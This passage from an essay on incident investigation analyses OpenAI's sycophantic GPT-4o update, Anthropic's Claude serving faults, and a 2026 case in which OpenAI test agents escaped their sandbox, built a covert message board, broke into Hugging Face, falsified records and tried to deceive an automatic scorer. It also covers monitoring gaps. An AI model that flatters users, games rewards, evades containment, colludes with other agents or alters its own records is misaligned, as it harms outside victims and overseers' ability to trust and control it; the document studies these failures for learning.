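The lesson could even lead people to blame the worker too much, as it did in an earlier version of the experiment with students who had read about the unsafe tyre. They had apparently corrected for the report's influence but not for their own tendency to blame a person. The professionals leaned the same way, though not significantly. A teacher who warns investigators about bias should therefore also have them practise looking for causes in the equipment, the workplace and the organisation.

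The experiment was small, with six people in one of its four groups. MacLean excluded anyone who failed a quiz on the lesson or another check, so the results describe people who had understood and remembered it. Participants gave their judgements in the same online session as the lesson, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until an accident six months later. They also did not interview anyone or collect evidence. Even so, this is better evidence than any of the commercial or university programmes can offer, and it shows that teaching can change how professionals judge causes.

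Investigators can also carry a pocket guide from CSRA, a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado. It prompts interviewers to ask themselves questions such as "Do I think I know what happened?" and whether they are treating earlier incidents as evidence. The second question addresses the mistake that MacLean's safety reports encouraged. Interviewers can easily skip such questions, though, and her results suggest that awareness alone corrects only the biases people recognise in themselves.

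### Can an analyst become an expert?

Experience helped MacLean's professionals in some ways, but they were still biased. They suggested about three explanations each, compared with about two for the students, and gave more weight to causes other than the worker and the tyre. The comparison is rough because MacLean changed the instructions slightly between the two experiments. *The Making of an Expert Detective*, a thesis on criminal investigation, likewise concludes that expertise may protect detectives against biased decisions, but that length of experience alone does not predict sound judgement.

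Psychologists have a good account of when experience produces expertise. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts generally can't. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because they can feel equally sure when the conditions aren't met.

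Incident analysts meet these conditions for only some of their skills. Interviewers get quick feedback, because they can hear whether people are opening up or giving one-word answers. Participants who read a draft can correct the timeline within days. The analyst's explanation of the causes is much harder to check. If the ticket company never has the same outage again, the analyst may have found the real problem, or the company may have been lucky. Recommendations can take a year to carry out, and by then the analyst may have changed jobs.

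Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be expert in some parts of their job but not others. An analyst may be excellent at interviewing but no better than a colleague at deciding which causes matter, yet she will probably feel equally confident in both. Her colleagues may also trust her equally in both, because a vivid and accurate account of the event makes her recommendations sound better than they are.

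Bad feedback is worse than none, because it can strengthen an investigator's mistaken beliefs. MacLean mentions an estimate that human error directly causes 70% of workplace incidents, and points out that such figures probably come from investigators' own reports. If investigators tend to blame workers, the statistics will show that workers are usually to blame, and the next investigator will feel that long experience has confirmed her judgement.

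Simulated investigations could provide more accurate feedback. In *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) developed exercises in which participants had to decide what information to ask for, as in a real case, instead of judging a finished summary. They used these to compare investigations with and without job aids, and to teach students about bias and thoroughness. A software company could similarly plant a fault in a test system, let one team respond to it and ask a learner to investigate. The trainer would know the technical cause and which clues the learner had missed. However, a planted fault has no organisational causes, such as budget cuts or poor management, so the exercise would test reconstruction and interviewing better than the ability to explain an organisation's part in a failure.

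When a learner investigates a real incident, an experienced analyst could sit in on the interviews and comment on the learner's questions the same day. Two analysts could occasionally investigate the same incident separately and compare their explanations. If they disagree, at least one has missed or misjudged something, and they can go back to the evidence to find out what.

An organisation could also ask its analysts to predict, for each recommendation, what should change and by when. The ticket company's analyst might predict that once the graph is on the on-call screen, engineers who have never worked on the database team will recognise a shortage of connections within ten minutes. The company could test this in a drill the following month instead of waiting for another outage. Most recommendations are harder to test, but analysts are unlikely to get better at predicting if they never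 find out whether they were right.

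## Two AI laboratories explain faulty models in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the rival chatbot Claude, each published a postmortem about a model that kept running but gave worse answers. OpenAI's model had become too agreeable. Anthropic's model was sound, but faults in the systems that served it to users degraded some of its answers.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

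OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT between major releases. During reinforcement learning, one stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI rates each response with several reward signals. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. One signal may reflect whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

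On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and everyone had it by Friday. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them, even when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

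OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" but did not explain how the update had passed its checks. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, covers the training, the checks before release and the decision to go ahead. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem.

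The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users score them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, and training makes the model more flattering even though the individual scores haven't changed.

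### Good numbers and an uneasy team

OpenAI's automated tests generally supported the release, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. These users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

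Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work had not reached the people who approved releases. OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh the testers' impression against measurements, and they relied on the measurements.

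The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the article places this before the decision to release. An investigator with access to the channel could settle the matter by checking the content and dates of its first few messages. The answer matters because the remedy depends on whether people had named the problem or only had a vague feeling about it.

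### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's problems lasted longer and were harder to detect. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September.

| Fault | Introduced | What users noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | Generally worse answers | Fix from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
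| A wrong setting on some of the servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | Setting reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | Inconsistent answers, because the likeliest next word sometimes disappeared | Code withdrawn from 4 September, model by model |

Because of the first fault, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model initially went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once a server had answered somebody, it tended to receive that person's later messages too, so some users had repeated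 problems while others noticed none.

The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports didn't point to any one cause. The third was also hidden by an earlier workaround. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking at random among the more likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely word was occasionally missing from the list, and they added a workaround. The following August they traced this to parts of the calculation running at different numerical precisions. They corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. Removing it exposed the third fault, a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly. Whether the bug appeared depended on things like whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work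 once and fail the next time.

Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own tests did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the test results were noisy.

A rough calculation shows how little such a test can detect. If a model normally scores 80% on a 500-question test but has only a 60% chance of answering a misrouted question correctly, misrouting 0.8% of the questions lowers its average score by 0.16 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points from one run to the next. Misrouting 16% of the questions lowers the average by 3.2 points, which an engineer could still attribute to chance.

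Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This is a good rule, but it kept engineers from seeing the evidence in bad answers that they needed to reproduce the bugs, whereas a hospital investigator can ask for the patient's notes.

### Two companies analysing themselves

Both companies published quickly. OpenAI released its full account four days after it began restoring the old model, and listed the company as the author. Anthropic published its postmortem on 17 September, about six weeks after the first fault began but only five days after it announced on its public status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). The postmortem is credited to Sam McAllister, who thanks several colleagues. Neither company says whether the writer had any part in the events, which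 Etsy would have wanted to know about anyone leading a review.

The two accounts are uneven in explaining why people acted as they did. Anthropic explains its engineering decisions well, including why removing the workaround looked safe. Engineers had used the shortcut because it was much faster and its errors were supposed to affect only very unlikely words. Anthropic says much less about the weeks before the investigation. It admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", but doesn't say who was reading the complaints or what would have persuaded them to act sooner.

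OpenAI says it made the decision because the users who tried the model liked it. It then judges the decision with hindsight, writing that the testers "were hinting at something important" and that it should have paid closer attention. A reader would want to know how often testers had found an update slightly off before, and how those updates turned out. Allspaw asked the same kind of question about the 97 emails at Knight Capital. That history would show whether OpenAI ignored an unusual warning or followed its normal practice of releasing updates despite testers' doubts.

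According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's newspaper investigation, the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the team in charge of it by April 2025, so a version that brought people back looked like a success. The investigation also shows that OpenAI's account starts too late, as a London Protocol review would if it examined only the last hours of a labour. In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was sycophantic too, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose its improvements in maths, science and coding. Yet in its postmortem OpenAI presents this version as the more balanced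 one and treats the incident as over.

Sorting the contributing factors shows where each company looked:

| | Technical | Organisational |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new reward signal based on users' ratings; several changes that together weakened the main signal | No sycophancy test before release; no formal rule that a personality problem could stop a release; user data that outweighed testers' doubts |
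| Anthropic | Misrouted requests; a wrong server setting; a compiler bug hidden by a workaround | Dependence on noisy tests; no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes; privacy limits on reading conversations |

The organisational factors Anthropic identifies all concern information. It doesn't discuss staffing, workload or pressure to release new features, so readers can't tell whether these mattered. OpenAI goes further by admitting that people made a wrong judgement, but it doesn't examine why they relied so heavily on the numbers.

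### What became of the promises

Both companies ended with a list of actions. The VA's action hierarchy, which ranks actions by how little they rely on people's memory and care, gives roughly this result:

| Action | Strength | Evidence from later reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: give testers' impressions more weight | Weaker | Unclear |
| OpenAI: test for sycophancy before each release | Intermediate | OpenAI reports much less sycophancy in newer models |
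| OpenAI: let behaviour problems block a release | Intermediate, or stronger if a failed test stops it automatically | Unclear |
| Anthropic: encourage users to report problems | Weaker | Users' reports were again essential in 2026 |
| Anthropic: develop more sensitive tests | Intermediate | Tests again missed faults in 2026 |
| Anthropic: test the live service continuously | Intermediate | In 2026 Anthropic quickly ruled out a fault in its servers |
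| Anthropic: replace the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation | Stronger | Done before the postmortem appeared |

Most of these are better than the reminders and training that hospitals tend to choose, but software companies have an easier job because they can rewrite what failed.

OpenAI seems to have made progress on sycophancy. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. The figure is OpenAI's own, but researchers at two universities and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce also found later models safer in this respect. By the time of the Journal's report, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o. The Journal linked several deaths to long conversations with it, though this does not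 prove that the chatbot caused the deaths.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a related fault, in which its models started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI had been training the models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who selected it, and the reward signal for this personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, probably because OpenAI reused some of the models' own output as training material.

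The model's talk of goblins hurt nobody, but a reward signal had again changed a model's behaviour in a way that no test caught, and OpenAI took months to find the cause. By then GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI had to instruct it not to talk about goblins. The hierarchy classes such an instruction as a weak action and removing the reward signal, which OpenAI also did, as a strong one. The investigation was more thorough than the one in 2025. Staff compared responses to the same task with and without words like "goblin", found the reward signal that scored responses with those words higher, and tracked the habit's spread during training.

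Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, again describes three overlapping changes. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default, because long pauses had made the program look frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. On 16 April, it instructed the model to write less between steps, which made its code worse. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic again had difficulty telling the complaints from normal variation.

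Anthropic's usual tests had shown no harm from the instruction to write less, but a broader set run during the investigation found a 3% drop in one evaluation. According to InfoQ (2026), staff also missed the faults because they were using different versions of the program from the public. So the more sensitive tests Anthropic had promised were either not enough or not applied to this part of the product. Anthropic confirmed straight away that the servers behind Claude were not to blame this time, whereas in 2025 it had taken weeks to discover that they were. The earlier work may have helped, though Anthropic doesn't claim so.

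The 2026 episode also showed a way around the privacy problem, because an outsider was able to study whole sessions in bulk, which Anthropic's engineers can't freely do with other people's work. Stella Laurenzo, whose audit InfoQ describes, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files in which Claude used tools 234,760 times. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms she described closely match the faults Anthropic found.

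### Incidents with and without an error message

Two larger collections help to show how unusual these cases are. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 high-severity incidents that a Microsoft service for running AI models had between April and June 2025. They assigned each incident to one of four causes:

| Cause | Incidents | Share |
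|---|---|---|
| The inference engine, the software that runs the model, for example when a request takes too long | 94 | 60% |
| Infrastructure, such as broken machines | 31 | 20% |
| Model configuration, such as missing or wrong settings | 25 | 16% |
| Operations, such as badly set alerts | 6 | 4% |

Engineers who labelled a sample of 31 incidents a second time agreed closely with the first labels (kappa 0.89). However, when an incident had several causes, the rule was to choose whichever came first in the written summary. The engineers could therefore agree almost perfectly on a label that depended on the order in which the summary mentioned the causes.

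Automatic monitoring caught 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them. Every incident in the sample came with an error code, which made detection easier. The most common code, in 74% of cases, was the general one for a server failure. Only about five of the 156 incidents mainly involved invalid output. GPT-4o's flattery would not have appeared in such a sample, because every server was working and every response arrived on time.

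Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in a different kind of system, which combines a model with other components such as a search tool. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while giving wrong results. Such failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a company rebuilt its document index with a new model but kept processing users' questions with the old one. The system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

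The figures come from open-source projects and a few companies, and include only incidents with a documented cause. Silent faults that nobody noticed are missing, so the true average delay is probably longer. Paul and Nandy also left out organisational causes such as too few staff on call, as studies of technical incidents often do.

A fault in a model's behaviour can also cause harm gradually. Months of flattering agreement may reinforce a delusion, even if no single message looks alarming. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so its staff had no figures they could have used to spot the problem.

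The hardest difference from an outage is that people disagree about what correct behaviour is. Everyone agrees that a server returning errors is faulty, but users in OpenAI's A/B tests preferred the sycophantic model. When OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let them choose a friendlier personality. In September 2026 some users still thought ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, while TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* described five tests and reached a different view. Anthropic's reduction in default reasoning raises a similar difficulty. The software did what Anthropic intended, and the change counts as a fault mainly because users preferred slower, better answers.

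An investigator therefore has to decide what the model should have done before looking for the reason it did something else. A written standard such as the Model Spec helps because it existed before the incident, so hindsight couldn't have shaped it, but it can't settle every case. The staff who traced the goblins also found too many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the models' answers, but concluded that most of the frogs were legitimate.

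## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion: an internal and an outside investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software when some of the AI agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Over the next few days about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results, sometimes for days.)

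On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion, its own response and its plans to prevent another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

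### What OpenAI's staff knew at each warning

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they could all install software from one internal server, called Artifactory. Agents in training runs began leaving each other notes there. OpenAI dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent asked for a file it needed for its task but didn't have. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw some of the forbidden internet access.

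OpenAI describes the team's discovery in one sentence, without identifying the team or saying whether the team told anyone. The team may have seen nothing alarming. Models often find unintended ways to score well in training, and OpenAI describes dealing with this as a constant effort, so an agent asking around for a missing file could have looked like another quirk to fix.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the same test that later led to the break-in. They recognised that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

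It isn't clear that the staff on call should have stopped it. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory only the day before, and OpenAI first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July, so the staff probably didn't know. They were also looking at a hacking test, which presumably sets off more security alerts than most research does. OpenAI doesn't say how often such alerts had proved harmless before, and the same information is missing for the 97 emails at Knight Capital. The VA's rules for hospital investigators would require a preceding cause for the decision not to stop it, and OpenAI gives none.

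Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. The next day, responders found accounts and software on it that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started using a rebuilt server. They also blocked the weakness the agents had exploited and reported it to Artifactory's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July.

This was a thorough response to a server flaw, and restarting must have looked safe to people who thought they were dealing with one. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at the time of the message board or of the significance of agents communicating. The repair closed one route out but did not change the agents' tendency to look for others. Early on 8 July an agent reached the internet through a different weakness, and by the end of that day agents had a new message board.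 Knight Capital made a similar repair after its first trading loss.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Whoever made the enquiry may never have heard of the events of 5 July, though it looks absurd now.

OpenAI discovered its agents' link to the Hugging Face intrusion after an alert about a different attack. On 19 July, its monitoring detected agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours, but did not yet suspect a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. Its investigators had also found the same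 outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI doesn't say when they found that name, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face could have made the link sooner.

### How the signals got lost

According to the account, responders knew about the message board on 27 June. About a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response were deciding whether the tests could restart, and they still did not know about it.

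The nearest OpenAI comes to an explanation is that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. This is plausible. A security engineer who sees a compromised server will fix the server, and a researcher who sees a model cheating will think about its training. Someone would have had to put the two together to realise that agents in separate runs were helping each other to get out. But OpenAI doesn't show that this is what happened, and several basic questions remain:

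- Whom did the team in May tell, if anyone?
- Did the staff on call on 27 June write down what they had learned about the message board, and did the responders on 5 July read it?
- Who approved the restart, and what did they know about the earlier alert?
- Was anyone under pressure to finish the tests by a certain date?

A few interviews could probably answer all of these questions. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to misbehaving models in training and testing, so it may already have the answers. It also concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This is the same "should have noticed" judgement, made about a company instead of an engineer. Outside lawyers took part in the response, and some of the technical experts were there to assist them. That is normal after an intrusion like this, but it may not encourage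 people to say frankly who knew what.

OpenAI's planned changes suggest what it thinks went wrong. It has extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and it claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but people also received the alert on 27 June and let the run continue. A more important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The 27 June alert was real, so this rule would have favoured stopping the run. OpenAI also plans to decide which teams must take part in a response and who can order a pause.

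A rule like this still depends on tired people following it. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, which would rank higher on the VA's action hierarchy.

### Impossible tasks and rewarded habits

OpenAI explains its models' behaviour better than its staff's. Its researchers found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. These findings fit the explanation that agents that could not solve their tasks kept going and tried increasingly improper methods.

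It is less clear how many of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If models have solved 78% of the tasks honestly, at most 22% can be impossible, so either the estimate is too high or some of the correct answers came from cheating. A company that uses the test to measure its models should know which explanation is right.

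OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that it had been rewarding similar behaviour. One task told an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took more control of its computer than it was supposed to have, changed the time and received a positive reward. This kind of out-of-bounds behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate through channels nobody had given them.

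OpenAI found these latent conditions by searching old records for behaviour it now knew was important. That is a sensible use of hindsight, but it doesn't show how noticeable the behaviour was among millions of other runs at the time.

### Three people and 70,000 messages

OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation on 29 July, and the three investigators started work at its offices that evening. They expected to have two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

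The investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question.

The investigators had two main sources of evidence. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's run, which included the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and about how OpenAI had assembled the data. They couldn't question the main model, an internal research model that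 accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

The chain of thought partly makes up for this. Agents write their reasoning as they work, whereas an engineer who describes an outage a week later already knows how it ended. In this case, the reasoning explained why agents on the message board spent days looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, even though they had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers, which OpenAI's version did not do. An investigator with only a list of the agents' commands could easily have concluded that they were hiding from OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues found little evidence of that.

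This is local rationality applied to software, and it works surprisingly well. But a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its actions, so an investigator should check it against what the agent did, as she would check an engineer's memory.

### What changed with each visit

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
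| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, because the full message board arrived late on the last day | How OpenAI had selected the transcripts |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | What kinds of message agents sent, and how they reasoned about ethics | How sophisticated the cooperation was, and whether important events were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | How the agents' joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records | A small amount of missing activity, and errors by AI analysts |

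The extra data filled gaps and also corrected mistakes. On the first two visits, the investigators thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third, they learned it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others. They also found the falsified records only on the third visit. If they had published after two days, as they first planned, they would have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves and trusted records that some agents had altered.

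The investigators nearly had to publish with much less data. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, and said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It changed its mind after the investigators warned in their second draft that they might be missing important events, and its own check confirmed how much was missing.

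### Testing for missing evidence

To find out how much they were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If they had a complete set of transcripts, they would find every author.

On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and identified six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and identified the writers of 25%. Allowing for some that OpenAI had missed, the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

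On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them. They linked another six to an agent in the set without finding the exact action, and failed to find the author of one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That is reasonable, although with a sample of only 100 messages, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

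Other investigators could easily copy this check. A hospital reviewer could pick ten calls at random from a ward's telephone records and see whether her timeline accounts for them.

The check can only detect missing evidence about agents that used the main message board. OpenAI selected the final transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so almost all of them came from agents that had found it. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests, and about 1,200 used the board. Of the 533 that were active there around the start of the attack, over 90% joined in. That alarming figure describes agents that had already gone looking for a way round their task. Hospitals have the same problem when they investigate only cases that ended badly. Comparing these agents with a sample that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board would have helped to show why they joined in.

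The records were also unreliable in places. Some agents' environments had restarted and lost recent activity, and some transcripts stopped early. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would be harder to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents regained access that probably let them delete messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, though they had no transcripts from that day.

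The investigators had to estimate the timeline because the transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended, but not when each action took place. They found moments when an agent saw the time and estimated the other times from those. To test the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from the others. In about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, which makes the test easier than the real task, so the errors are probably larger where an agent went a long time without seeing a clock.

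### AI agents as incident analysts

Three people could not have read all this. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). If they averaged two million, which is probably a low guess, one person reading full-time would need about 65 years to read them all.

The investigators had other AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and used computing credits worth about $400,000. The AI analysts searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They rated each example they found, wrote reports and produced most of the figures. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

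Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about how often this went wrong. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them still missed the ones from the agent that had started the message board.

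During the attack, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it a harmless test. The AI analyst that described this did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to separate explaining an action from excusing it, and the investigators worry that their report may therefore be too charitable to the agents.

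Results also depended on how the investigators defined what they were looking for. By one count, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their records. Earlier counts came to about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering.

The AI analysts were also not fully independent, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no case of it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have. A model from another company could have reread a sample of the transcripts, if OpenAI had been willing to share them. People could also have labelled a few hundred passages and published how far they agreed with the AI analysts, corrected for chance, which would have been more informative to readers than spot checks.

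Using AI analysts was still the right decision. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had that much time. Some of the AI analysts' findings deserve more trust than others because they are easier to check. When an AI analyst finds the action that produced a particular message, a person can compare the two. When it summarises why a hundred agents joined an attack, a person would have to read most of the same material to check the summary. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output from several of the 12 searches. The AI analysts had eased the shortage of people to read the material, but there were still too few skilled people to judge the findings.

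### Was the outside investigation independent?

The title calls the investigation independent, but that is easy to dispute. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and supplied all the transcripts, the AI analysts and the credits to run them. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. It saw several drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. METR also needs good relations with AI companies if it wants to be invited back.

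The agreed questions are a more serious limitation than the redactions. They concerned the agents and excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated, whether its planned remedies were adequate, and the events in training since May. Even an honest investigator can't criticise company decisions that she can't examine. In Tempe, Uber supplied much of the evidence but had no say in which questions the NTSB could ask.

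Wijk and colleagues answer part of this case. METR took no payment, but it accepted the free credits, as its policy allows. OpenAI agreed at the outset that Wijk and colleagues could publish the general scope and terms of their work. They marked important redactions where they occurred, and they state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Most of the marked redactions concern technical details, but one covers how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which readers would want to know.

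The outside investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. They also note that OpenAI was forthcoming, answered their questions and gave them more data than it had first offered.

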